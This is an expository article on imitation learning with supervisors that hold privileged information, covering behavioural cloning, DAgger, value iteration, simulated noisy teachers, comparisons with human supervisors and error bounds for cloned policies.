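# Privileged-information supervision in imitation learning experiments

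## Imitation learning with a supervisor that knows more than the learner

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from a supervisor that already knows how to do it. The supervisor can be a person or another program. An early success was ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon University system from 1988 that learned to steer a vehicle by copying a human driver. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) report in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that ALVINN's neural network had one hidden layer of five units.

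ALVINN's camera and its human driver had roughly the same view of the road. In many later experiments, the supervisor has information that the learner never gets. For example, it may read the positions of all the cars from the simulator's memory while the learner gets only camera images, or it may have the worked solution to a problem that the learner must solve without it. Researchers use such supervisors to compare training methods because they take few resources to run and are easy to adjust, but using them can also make results meaningless in several ways.

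### The parts of an imitation learning task

A task runs in steps. At each step $t$ the environment is in a *state* $s_t$, meaning everything about the situation that bears on what can happen next. The agent takes an *action* $a_t$, the state changes, and the environment may pay a reward $r_t$. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. The usual measure of its quality is its expected return:

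$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return of all, given full information about the situation.

At step $t$, an agent receives an *observation* $o_t$. This observation determines the state under full observability, but not under partial observability. For example, a driver waiting behind a lorry may be unable to see the traffic light, whose colour is part of the state. The lorry will move when the light changes, so the driver can recover most of the missing information by watching for a few seconds. Similarly, *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single camera image does not show how fast a robot is moving, though a short run of recent images can. Policies under partial observability therefore often take a history of observations and actions as input. Sometimes no amount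 of history is enough, and the learner has to act on a guess.

A *demonstration* is a recording of the supervisor doing the task, usually stored as pairs of observation and action. *Behavioural cloning* is the simplest way to learn from one: treat the pairs as a labelled dataset and run ordinary supervised learning, with the observation as the input and the supervisor's action as the label. For $N$ recorded pairs and a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, a standard loss is the negative log-likelihood:

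$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)$$

The loss for a pair is about 0.11 if the clone gives the supervisor's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, researchers often use squared or absolute error instead.

This formula does not include the reward. The clone is trained to reproduce the supervisor's actions, whether or not they make sense for an agent that sees only what the clone sees. As Osa and colleagues describe, maximising likelihood also makes the fitted policy average over the different things the supervisor does. If the supervisor turns left half the time and right half the time in situations that look identical to the learner, the clone learns to turn each way with probability one half.

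### What the supervisor may know

*Privileged information* is information, very often hidden state, that the supervisor may use but the learner does not receive as input. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gave a driving supervisor an overhead map of lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. The learner received images from one forward-facing camera, its own speed, and a command such as "turn left".

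The supervisor may instead know the goal. Lecture slides by Bagnell, also titled *Learning by Cheating*, describe simulated robots that have to run at a target speed. The supervisor sees the target speed, while the learner sees only whether it is going fast enough.

The supervisor may also have the optimal policy itself. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues labelled by hand the best action in every state of a small Pac-Man grid and a small Frogger grid, then built a simulated supervisor from the labels. Their learner sees the whole board and lacks only the knowledge of what to do, so in principle it can learn to play exactly as the labels prescribe. Chen and colleagues' car may never match its supervisor at a blind corner, however long it trains, because it cannot see everything the supervisor can.

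Privileged information can also include events that happen after the prediction is made. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of predicting, before surgery, how a patient will be three weeks after it. Records of past patients also contain complications during surgery and symptoms in the following weeks. The model can use these in training, but they don't yet exist when it makes a prediction for a new patient.

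With language models, the privileged information is usually a reference answer. In the Google DeepMind study *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) gave a coaching model the correct solution to a mathematics problem, or the results of private tests on a piece of code, and withheld both from the model it coached.

These kinds overlap (a full worked solution is close to a list of optimal actions), but they differ in how much the learner could discover on its own. It can find a hidden target speed through trial and error, but not a complication in next week's surgery. The learner can also have more information than the supervisor. Osa and colleagues mention robots that record more, and more accurately, than the people teaching them, in which case the demonstrations may be poor ones for that robot.

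### Who does what, and who sees what

A supervisor can be a *demonstrator*, who performs the task and leaves a recording for the learner to study, or a *feedback provider*, who lets the learner act and then comments on or corrects what it did. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the feedback provider to a sports coach, who is often useful despite typically being unable to perform at the athlete's level. The feedback can be just "right" or "wrong", as in Griffith and colleagues' two games. It can also be a sentence of advice or, as in the DAgger algorithm, the action the supervisor would have taken.

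Demonstrations cover the situations a competent supervisor gets into, while feedback covers the ones the learner gets into. A learner that drifts away from the demonstrations has no examples to follow, so its errors compound, which Zhang and colleagues count among the major drawbacks of behavioural cloning. One supervisor can provide both kinds of teaching. Chen and colleagues first had their learner clone the informed supervisor's choices on recorded drives, then let the learner drive and had the supervisor label whatever situations it got into.

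Besides the supervisor and the learner, an experiment needs an environment, which holds the state, and an evaluator, which scores the result.

| Role | What it may see | In Chen and colleagues' driving experiment | In Klissarov and colleagues' mathematics experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The whole state | The driving simulator, with every road user's position | The reference solution and the conversation so far |
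| Supervisor | The learner's situation plus the privileged information | The overhead map, the speed and the command | The conversation and the reference solution |
| Learner | Its own observations and the permitted teaching signal | Camera image, speed and command; in training, the route points the supervisor would choose | The problem and the supervisor's messages |
| Evaluator | The learner's behaviour and the true outcome | Whether the car reaches its goal within the time limit | Whether the final answer is correct |

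One program can serve in two roles. Klissarov and colleagues can use the same model as supervisor and learner, in which case the two differ only in their prompts. Their automatic answer checker scores the learner and also determines when the supervisor intervenes and when training gives a reward. The learner therefore learns partly from the checker's verdicts, and a designer has to count them as a training signal. The evaluator nearly always needs privileged information of its own, because marking an answer requires knowing what a correct one looks like.

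### From hidden information to language models

The term "privileged information" comes from statistical learning theory. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vashist and Vapnik (2009) developed an idea that Vapnik had first called "Learning Using Hidden Information". Ordinary training data are pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. Vashist and Vapnik add a description $x^*$, available only for the training examples, to form triplets $(x, x^*, y)$. The goal is still to learn a rule that predicts $y$ from $x$ alone.

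Vapnik and Izmailov explain why the privileged information $x^*$ might help in terms of the number of training examples needed. If some rule in the permitted set classifies the training data without error, the bound on the learned rule's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the number of examples. If no rule does, the bound on the excess over the training error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. By their estimate, 320 examples in the first case are about as useful as 100,000 in the second. An oracle that told the learner how far the best available rule falls short on each training example would restore the faster rate, because the learner would no longer have to estimate those shortfalls from the data. No real teacher knows the shortfalls, but privileged information such as a pathologist's written report on a biopsy image might help the learner estimate them. The faster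 rate has been proved for the oracle, but Vapnik and Izmailov call it a guess that a good human teacher can come close to it.

In this framework, the learning algorithm receives $x^*$ directly during training. In the imitation experiments, normally only the supervisor receives $x^*$, and the learner gets only the actions or comments that the supervisor produces from it. The learner therefore gets less information about $x^*$, and the experimenter has to prevent any more from reaching the learner.

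Bagnell traces using a computer as the teacher back to a 2011 experiment on the game Super Mario Bros. The idea spread in robotics around 2019 to 2021. Chen and colleagues argued that driving from a camera combines two hard problems, learning to see and learning to act. They said an informed supervisor separates these problems because it learns to act with perception already solved, and the learner then mainly has to learn to see. Their car was the first to complete every task in the original benchmark of CARLA, a driving simulator.

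A year later, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) used the same method for a four-legged robot in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. The supervisor had access to the exact terrain and the robot's contact with it, while the learner had only joint sensors and a motion sensor in the body. The learner walked through mud, snow and running water, none of which it had encountered in the simulator, and controlled two robots through four hour-long competition missions without a failure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the influence of Chen and colleagues' work to the fact that the finished system runs on ordinary sensor input, whatever information its supervisor had. The method is still in use, for instance in *PTLD* (2026), which applies it to robot hands with a sense of touch.

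Researchers later applied this kind of supervision to language models. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, applied Vapnik's term to models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In one popular variety, on-policy self-distillation, the supervisor is the learner's own model with extra information in its prompt, such as a reference solution. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, put the number of works on that variety alone at more than two hundred.

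### Why experimenters choose this design

One reason to use a program with privileged information as the supervisor is that people are sometimes hard to recruit to do the task well, produce enough data, and assign values to the alternatives, according to Bagnell's slides. Such a program can do all three. Chen and colleagues used about four hours of simulated driving by a hand-written autopilot to train a supervisor that could provide supervision in any situation, for every possible command at once. Lee and colleagues needed an informed supervisor for their project to work. They had tried to train the sensor-only walker directly by reinforcement learning (trial and error on a reward), but it failed to learn to walk in a reasonable time. The informed supervisor learned quickly, and the walker could then learn from it. With language models, the advantage is that the teaching doesn't require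 a stronger model.

The other reason is control, which matters more for comparing methods. A human teacher's reliability is unknown and changes from hour to hour. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) used simulated supervisors to keep human inconsistency and limited attention out of the comparison. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) adds that human feedback is so expensive that many studies rely on a handful of people, so chance results can be mistaken for real ones. Its simulated supervisor has separate settings for how often it gives feedback and how much of that feedback is random.

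Griffith and colleagues simulated a supervisor that comments on an action with probability $L$ and is correct with probability $C$. They compared their own method, Advise, with three others, scoring each by how much more reward it gained than a learner with no feedback. In Pac-Man with constant, perfect feedback, Advise scored 0.77 and the next best method, Action Biasing, scored 0.58. With feedback on half the actions and 80 per cent of it correct, Action Biasing scored 0.25 and Advise 0.13. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the supervisor's feedback, which an experiment with only one setting of $L$ and $C$ would not have shown.

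Experimenters can also vary how much privileged information the supervisor receives. Penaloza and colleagues turned the same successful runs into three kinds of privileged information: every tool call with its details, the tool names alone, and short hints. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave the supervisor the full solution, only the final answer, or the solution to an unrelated problem, while the learner always saw only the problem.

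Changing the supervisor is informative only if the experimenter knows what else changed with it. Advise was given the value of $C$, which indicates how far to trust the teacher, and its rivals were not. Griffith and colleagues reasonably reply that the rivals had no parameter for it, but some of Advise's lead may still come from having that information. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) gives a clearer example. In its experiments on Qwen, a family of language models, learners improved considerably even when the supervisor had no reference answer. Supplying the answer or a full solution trace added about 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero, though a cleaned-up solution showed modest signs of helping. An experimenter who compared the learners only with the untrained model would have credited the whole gain to the privileged information.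 An experiment with an informed supervisor must therefore build that supervisor, limit what passes to the learner and score the outcome correctly before a difference between two training methods counts as evidence about the methods.

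## Building a supervisor that knows the right action

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the supervisor can be a person, a scripted controller or a previously trained policy. Some benchmarks include one. LLF-Bench provides simulated feedback in words, and *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated experts for agents that must decide when to ask for help. If a benchmark has no supervisor, the designer has to build one and measure how good it is, because its mistakes will affect the learner's score.

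### Solving a small environment exactly

When the environment is small and its rules are known, dynamic programming finds the optimal policy. It works with *action values*. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. A common way to compute it is value iteration, which starts with a guess $V_0(s)$ for the value of every state, often zero, and improves all the guesses in repeated sweeps:

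$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_k(s')\bigr]$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Take a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with an exit to the right of C. The agent can step right, wait or step left, and stepping left in A leaves it in A. Going through the exit pays 10 and ends the episode. Nothing else pays, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The first sweep gives C a value of 10, because the exit is one step away. The second gives B a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the third gives A 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The fourth changes nothing, so the values are final. One more step of lookahead gives the action values:

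| Cell | Step right | Wait | Step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| B | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |

Waiting in C is worth 9 because the agent can still leave one step later. Without discounting, waiting would be worth 10, the same as leaving, so a supervisor could wait forever even though it chose a best action at every step.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) shows that if rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, every sweep multiplies the largest error in the supervisor's values by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to the optimal ones. Therefore, if the last sweep changed no value by more than $\delta$, no value is wrong by more than $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is 0.09, and the supervisor's label is certainly correct wherever the values of the best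 two actions differ by more than about 0.16.

This approach requires a table with an entry for every state, which is infeasible for most robots. A designer can lay a grid over continuous positions and speeds, but Lee warns that the grid leaves out everything between its points. An exact solution for the grid is therefore only an approximate solution for the robot.

### From action values to teaching

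A demonstrator takes the action with the highest value, which in the corridor is always "step right". A supervisor that ranks actions sorts them by value. One that praises and blames subtracts the best available value from the value of the learner's action. In C this gives 0 for stepping right, −1 for waiting and −1.9 for stepping left. The supervisor can give the learner this number as a grade or use a cut-off to reduce it to "right" or "wrong". Waiting is wrong if the cut-off is 0 but right if it is −1, so the write-up should state the cut-off.

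The supervisor also needs to handle ties. On an open grid, two different moves often begin equally short paths to a corner. A supervisor that approves only the move its own policy would make marks the other as wrong, whereas one that uses action values can accept both.

Some supervisors compare two short clips of behaviour instead of single actions. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from such comparisons, includes a supervisor that prefers the clip with more reward. This works on the benchmark's tasks, which give reward at nearly every step. In the corridor, it would rate a clip of walking towards the exit and a clip of walking away as equally good, unless one of them included the exit.

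### Environments too large to solve

For navigation, a shortest-path search over a full map is exact and takes little compute, provided that the map is correct and path length is what matters. Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *PIRLNav*, call such demonstrations "free". On their task of finding an object, such as a plant, in an unfamiliar house, cloning 240,000 shortest paths gave a success rate of 6.4 per cent, against 64.1 per cent for cloning 77,000 human demonstrations. *Habitat-Web* (2022) had already found that agents trained to imitate an oracle's shortest paths were not accurate and did not search. The planner is given the object's position and goes straight to it, so its paths are optimal only for an agent with the map and never demonstrate how to look for the object.

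Planners for robot arms usually aim for a successful trajectory rather than an optimal one. *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) generates candidate grasps, ranks them, and plans a collision-free path from the approach to the release. It counts a trajectory as successful if it meets the task's goal condition, which doesn't show whether a shorter one exists. *MimicGen* (2023) notes that pre-programmed demonstrators are hard to extend to more complex tasks.

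Reinforcement learning on the full simulator state can produce a supervisor without a planner, but training may fail. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, trained such a supervisor for lifting a cube and for moving a can. On their other simulated tasks, the algorithm found no solution even after substantial tuning. Even when training succeeds, the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be optimal. The designer can compare its return with the highest score the task allows, repeat training from several random starts, and check the policy against value iteration on a version of the task small enough to solve. If a gap remains, the supervisor is more accurately described as the best policy found than as optimal.

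A stored trajectory takes almost no effort to reuse, and *MimicGen* turns a small set of human recordings into large datasets. A recording has labels only for the states it passes through. The designer can check a recording by replaying its actions from the starting state and confirming the return, provided the simulator state was saved. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) used public recordings of hammering that contained only observations. They suspected that some of the demonstrations had failed but could not easily check.

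People are the most expensive option. The 77,000 demonstrations that Ramrakhya and colleagues collected took about 2,378 hours, or nearly two minutes each. Telling people the answer makes their work easier and lets an experimenter check it. In *Dialogue Learning with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) showed paid online workers a question about films, the correct answers and a bot's reply, and asked them to respond as a teacher would. An experimenter can use the correct answers to count how often the workers praise a wrong reply.

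### Making a perfect supervisor worse by a known amount

A perfect supervisor is a good starting point because the designer can add faults to it in controlled amounts. The simplest fault is random error, where the supervisor gives the wrong verdict with probability $\epsilon$. Some studies instead replace the verdict with a random one, which causes fewer errors at the same rate. If a quarter of all right-or-wrong verdicts are replaced by coin tosses, half of those are correct by chance, so the supervisor is still right 87.5 per cent of the time.

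Another method makes errors depend on how much they matter. The supervisor picks each action with a probability given by a softmax over the action values, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random it is:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

In cell C, choosing between stepping right (10) and waiting (9) at temperature 1, the supervisor picks the better action, stepping right, 73 per cent of the time. If stepping left is also allowed, it steps right 66 per cent of the time, waits 24 per cent and steps left 10 per cent. The effect of the temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward in the corridor is multiplied by ten, the same supervisor chooses waiting over stepping right only about once in 22,000 times.

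*Residual Reward Models* (2025) tested both a softmax teacher and teachers with flip rates of 10 and 15 per cent, and explains why the difference matters. A softmax teacher is unreliable only on close calls, whereas a teacher whose labels flip at random is wrong equally often on easy and hard cases, so it produces labels that no reward function can explain. If both teachers are wrong 27 per cent of the time on a choice between 10 and 9, then on a choice between 10 and 5 the flipping teacher is still wrong 27 per cent of the time, but the softmax teacher is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

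A supervisor can also withhold feedback either at random or selectively. One that gives feedback on a random half of all steps provides less information but doesn't bias it. *B-Pref* includes a teacher that skips a question when both clips are poor, so the missing feedback is mostly about bad behaviour, which is most of what the learner does early in training.

Systematic bias does not average out with more feedback. The short-sighted teacher in the same benchmark, for example, multiplies a step's weight by 0.9 for each step it is from the end of the clip, so a step ten places from the end counts for about a third as much as the last one. A designer can introduce a similar bias in value iteration by computing the action values from a slightly wrong reward.

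Lee, Smith and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on four robot tasks with ten runs each, changing one property of the perfect teacher at a time. Both algorithms often did badly with a teacher that was wrong 10 per cent of the time or chose by softmax. But on the hard task of making a four-legged robot walk, a teacher that could declare a tie or skip a question was more useful than the perfect one, which always picked one of the two clips it compared. Forcing a teacher to choose between two nearly equal clips apparently does some harm, even when it chooses correctly.

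### What the control buys: the TAMER oracle

In TAMER, a method for learning from a trainer's praise and blame, the learner predicts how the trainer would judge each action and takes the one with the best predicted judgment. In *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, Karalus and Lindner asked whether the learner learns faster if the trainer adds to each "wrong" either "this other action would have been right here" or "that action would have been right in this other state".

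Their trainer was a policy they had first trained by reinforcement learning until it solved the task. They ran every version of the method from 25 random starts on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and walking to a goal on a grid. They used the task's own reward only for scoring, on a scale where a random agent gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Naming a better action sped up learning, while naming a better state helped less and worked poorly on some tasks. The general pattern held when feedback was less frequent. When they lowered the feedback's quality to 0.75, naming a better action still beat plain TAMER, but naming a better state had difficulty matching it.

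The last result shows how hard it is to give two methods the same amount of error. The low-quality trainer replaces some of its suggestions with random ones. A random action comes from a short list and may be nearly right, while a random state comes from a huge set and is almost surely useless. Karalus and Lindner attribute the difference to this, so the setting of 0.75 degraded state suggestions more than action suggestions.

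Few of these comparisons would have been practical with human trainers. The oracle has a label for every state the learner reaches, so Karalus and Lindner could also test a trainer that added correct advice about an unrelated state. This helped less than the counterfactual remarks, so the gain did not come just from more data. The scale also had a known maximum, anyone can repeat the runs, and they could vary the frequency of feedback while keeping everything else fixed. Karalus and Lindner still say that definite results need human trainers, and they did not measure how tiring counterfactual remarks would be to give.

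### Do the results carry over to people?

Human supervisors hesitate, solve the same problem in several ways and act on things that happened a minute ago. A synthetic supervisor that uses a softmax over exact action values does none of this, so a ranking of methods found with synthetic supervisors may not hold for human ones. Several groups have tested whether it does by running experiments with both.

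Li and colleagues had a bot answer 10,000 questions about films and collected feedback on the same answers from people and from three scripted teachers. One way of learning trains the bot to predict the teacher's reply. Another combines this with imitating answers known to be correct. A bot trained only on 1,000 questions with known answers scored 33.3 per cent. With no rewards on the new answers, the results were:

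| Source of feedback | Predicting the reply | Predicting the reply and imitating correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| People, in their own words | 35.8% | 43.1% |
| Script: right or wrong only | 18.8% | 38.2% |
| Script: gives the answer when the bot is wrong | 36.1% | 47.3% |
| Script: an even mix of the two | 32.8% | 45.9% |

Results with human teachers fell between those with the scripted teachers, and the content of the feedback made more difference than whether a person wrote it. But the choice of script still matters a good deal. An experimenter who used only a script that replies "right" or "wrong" would have dismissed prediction alone as worse than the starting bot, although it was slightly better with human teachers.

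Which method works better can depend on whether a person or a machine produced the demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with BCQ, an algorithm that also uses recorded rewards to estimate which actions were good. On machine-made recordings of the can task, BCQ succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time and cloning 64.7 per cent. Cloning did better on human recordings, with 95.3 per cent against 88.7 when one skilled person made them, and 86.0 per cent against 62.7 when six people of mixed skill did.

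The machine-made recordings also differed from the human ones in quality and number. They came from a policy saved at several stages of its training, so they mixed good behaviour with bad. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) reports 3,900 machine-made trajectories, against 200 or 300 from people. Mixed quality alone does not explain the reversal. When Mandlekar and colleagues paired a human success with a human failure from each starting position, cloning still scored higher, 64.0 to 44.7.

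Orsini and colleagues found a similar reversal in adversarial imitation, where a classifier learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the supervisor's and the learner is rewarded for fooling it. In a study of more than 500,000 trained agents, giving the classifier actions as well as states helped on most tasks with machine-made demonstrations and hurt with human ones. They conclude that machine-made demonstrations are a poor substitute for human data. But only two tasks had both kinds of demonstration, and in those tasks people could stop when they thought they had finished, while the learner always had to run for 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this mismatch caused the result about actions. In work on learning from feedback, *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that human and scripted teachers disagreed about which clip was better, and that older methods did better with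 the scripted teachers on some easy tasks.

Human supervisors also differ among themselves. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compared policies trained on 40 demonstrations from each of six people fitting a square nut onto a rod. Median time to success ranged from 7.6 to 18.8 seconds, depending on the demonstrator. Adding demonstrations by the worse operators to an equal number by the better ones roughly doubled or tripled the odds of success. In the earlier data of Mandlekar and colleagues, the same kind of addition raised the success rate of a clone with memory from 66.0 to 73.3 per cent but lowered that of a clone without memory from 58.7 to 46.7 per cent. People often succeed slowly and by roundabout routes, and neither random flips nor a softmax reproduces this behaviour well.

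The objection is therefore strongest for demonstrations, where the learner copies a whole style of acting, and weaker for feedback whose content matches what people would say. A designer can narrow the gap between synthetic and human supervisors by first watching a few people do the supervisor's job. The designer can measure how often they speak, how often they agree with the action values, and whether their mistakes occur in choices between actions of similar value, then set the synthetic supervisor to match.

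The final ranking still needs a check with people, which can be much smaller than the simulated study. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, tested their method with a simulated person first and then with real users. The simulated person chooses which feature of a robot's movement to comment on, such as its speed or height, using a softmax that favours features where a change would gain the most reward. Real users rated the method 23.9 per cent higher on average than learning from pairwise choices, and it took them 11.3 per cent less time.

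## Choosing between demonstrations, corrections and verbal feedback

A supervisor that has a value for every action can teach in several ways without any further knowledge. Suppose the learner in the three-cell corridor is in cell B and waits. Stepping right was worth 9 and waiting 8.1, and the supervisor can turn such values into any of these signals:

| Signal | What the learner receives | Most it can convey |
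|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | At the end, whether it got out | 1 bit per episode |
| Evaluation of an action | "Wrong" | 1 bit per action |
| Preference | A clip of moving from B to C is better than a clip of staying in B | 1 bit per pair |
| Suggested next action | "Step right" | 1.58 bits per state |
| Full demonstration | Right, right, right, starting from A | 1.58 bits per step, for a whole route |

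A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and identifying one of three actions takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Telling the learner "wrong" leaves two possible actions, while "step right" leaves one. The difference grows with the number of actions. With 16 actions, a right-or-wrong verdict still carries at most one bit, while a suggested action carries up to four.

Comparing a human demonstrator with a scripted grader changes the supervisor's knowledge, error rate and signal at once. If one supervisor provides both demonstrations and grades, only the signal and the algorithm needed to learn from it change. The difference in algorithm is hard to remove, because demonstrations are usually used for cloning and preferences for reinforcement learning on a learned reward.

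Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared feedback types by using the same training procedure for each. They generated six kinds of feedback from the same trained experts: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and preferences between such groups. In each of ten environments, they trained reward models of the same size on 10,000 items of each kind, then used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train an agent on each learned reward. Descriptions and preferences between groups generally worked best, but demonstrations worked best on a swimming task. A description in this experiment states the average reward of a group of situations, so a set of descriptions is close to a coarse copy of the reward function. The items also contain different amounts of information,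 since a rating is one number and a correction is an improved clip of up to 50 steps.

The order in the table is therefore not a ranking. The best choice of signal also depends on what the learner is supposed to acquire. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the reward function further than demonstrations or corrections can. Demonstrations from starting point A show that going right is better than every other route from A, but they don't show whether it is better to start in C than in A. A comparison can pair any two trajectories, including ones with different starting points. The proof concerns what each signal could convey with unlimited labels, not what a learner gets from a fixed number of them. The extra information about the reward may not help a learner that only has to copy actions.

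### Cloning and DAgger step by step

Demonstrations and corrections can use the same kind of label, the supervisor's action, and differ only in which situations are labelled, so they are the cleanest pair to compare. In behavioural cloning, the supervisor chooses every action during data collection and never responds to the learner's behaviour.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, adds a loop. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set it out as follows:

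1. The supervisor drives, and the learner clones the recording.
2. The learner drives with its current policy.
3. The supervisor labels every state the learner reached with the action it would have taken there. The learner's own action is still the one that moves the environment on.
4. The experimenter adds the new pairs to all the old ones and trains the next policy on the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

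In step 2, the supervisor can optionally take control for a share of the timesteps, and this share shrinks each round. This keeps the dataset from filling with states where early policies can spend a long time but a better policy would never go.

The Super Mario Bros. experiment to which Bagnell traces the use of computer teachers comes from this paper. The supervisor was a near-optimal planner that read the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly, while the learner received features of the screen image. Every method collected 5,000 labels per round for 20 rounds. The behavioural clone, trained only on recordings of the planner's play, stopped improving as its data grew. Its Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, and the recordings had no examples of getting free because the planner always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger's learner also got stuck, but the planner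 then labelled that position for it. It travelled about 2,980 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250, and 3,030 when the supervisor's share of control halved each round.

### How errors grow with the length of the task

Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of an episode of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\pi^*$ be the supervisor's policy. Suppose a clone disagrees with the supervisor at a rate $\epsilon$ *in the situations the supervisor visits*. The guarantee for cloning is then

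$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon .$$

If the learner disagrees at a rate $\epsilon$ *in the situations it visits itself*, the guarantee is

$$C(\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon .$$

Here $u$ measures recoverability as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor takes over immediately afterwards. In the corridor, the worst mistake is stepping left in C, which adds 1.9, so the learner can recover from any mistake. If one cell contained a pit, $u$ could be as large as $T$, and the two bounds would be the same.

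With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the cloning bound allows an extra cost of $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. This is the most any policy could cost, so the bound guarantees nothing. With $u = 1$, the other bound allows an extra cost of 1.

A bad case shows where the square comes from. Suppose a clone errs on 1 per cent of the supervisor's states, and its first error takes it somewhere it has no examples for, so it gets every step from then on wrong. The probability that it has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$. Summing this over the steps gives about 37 expected wrong steps in a 100-step task and 0.53 in a 10-step task, so a task ten times as long has about seventy times as many. A clone that could recover after each error would average 1 wrong step in the long task and 0.1 in the short one.

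DAgger is designed to achieve the smaller bound by training on the states the learner itself visits. Its guarantee adds a constant to that bound and needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. It also relies on the assumption that some policy available to the learner agrees with the supervisor's labels on the collected states. If the labels depend on something the learner can't see, $\epsilon$ may stay well above zero however many rounds the experimenter runs.

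### Why cloning can do better than the old bound, or much worse

The quadratic bound motivated a family of interactive methods. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that cloning with the log loss, the negative log-likelihood that most researchers use anyway, avoids this bound under fairly common conditions. The older argument estimates how often the clone disagrees with the supervisor per step, then multiplies by the length of the episode to allow for the damage a disagreement can do. Foster and colleagues instead estimate the chance that the clone disagrees anywhere in an episode. Clone and supervisor follow the same path until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, and the estimate needs no extra factor for compounding errors.

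If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$, the clone loses at most $R$ times that chance. For a supervisor that always takes the same action in the same state, $n$ recorded episodes, and a set of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies that includes the supervisor's own, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates, 1,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the clone loses at most 14 per cent of $R$, regardless of episode length. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$, and the bound on the loss grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. This is consistent with the example above. A 1 per cent error rate per step still means a 63 per cent chance of at least one error in 100 steps, and the theorem concerns how many recordings are needed to make that chance small.

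Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this in general, even if it queries the supervisor during training and mistakes do little harm in the environment. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, cloned policies trained on the same number of recordings did not get worse as episodes got longer.

The result requires policies that use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all do in practice, and supervisor behaviour that is *realisable*, meaning that some policy available to the learner could reproduce it. Griffith and colleagues' Pac-Man learner meets the realisability condition, but Chen and colleagues' car may not. When the supervisor's behaviour isn't realisable, a clone can fail in ways this theory doesn't cover. For example, it can latch, repeating its own last action as though the supervisor had chosen it.

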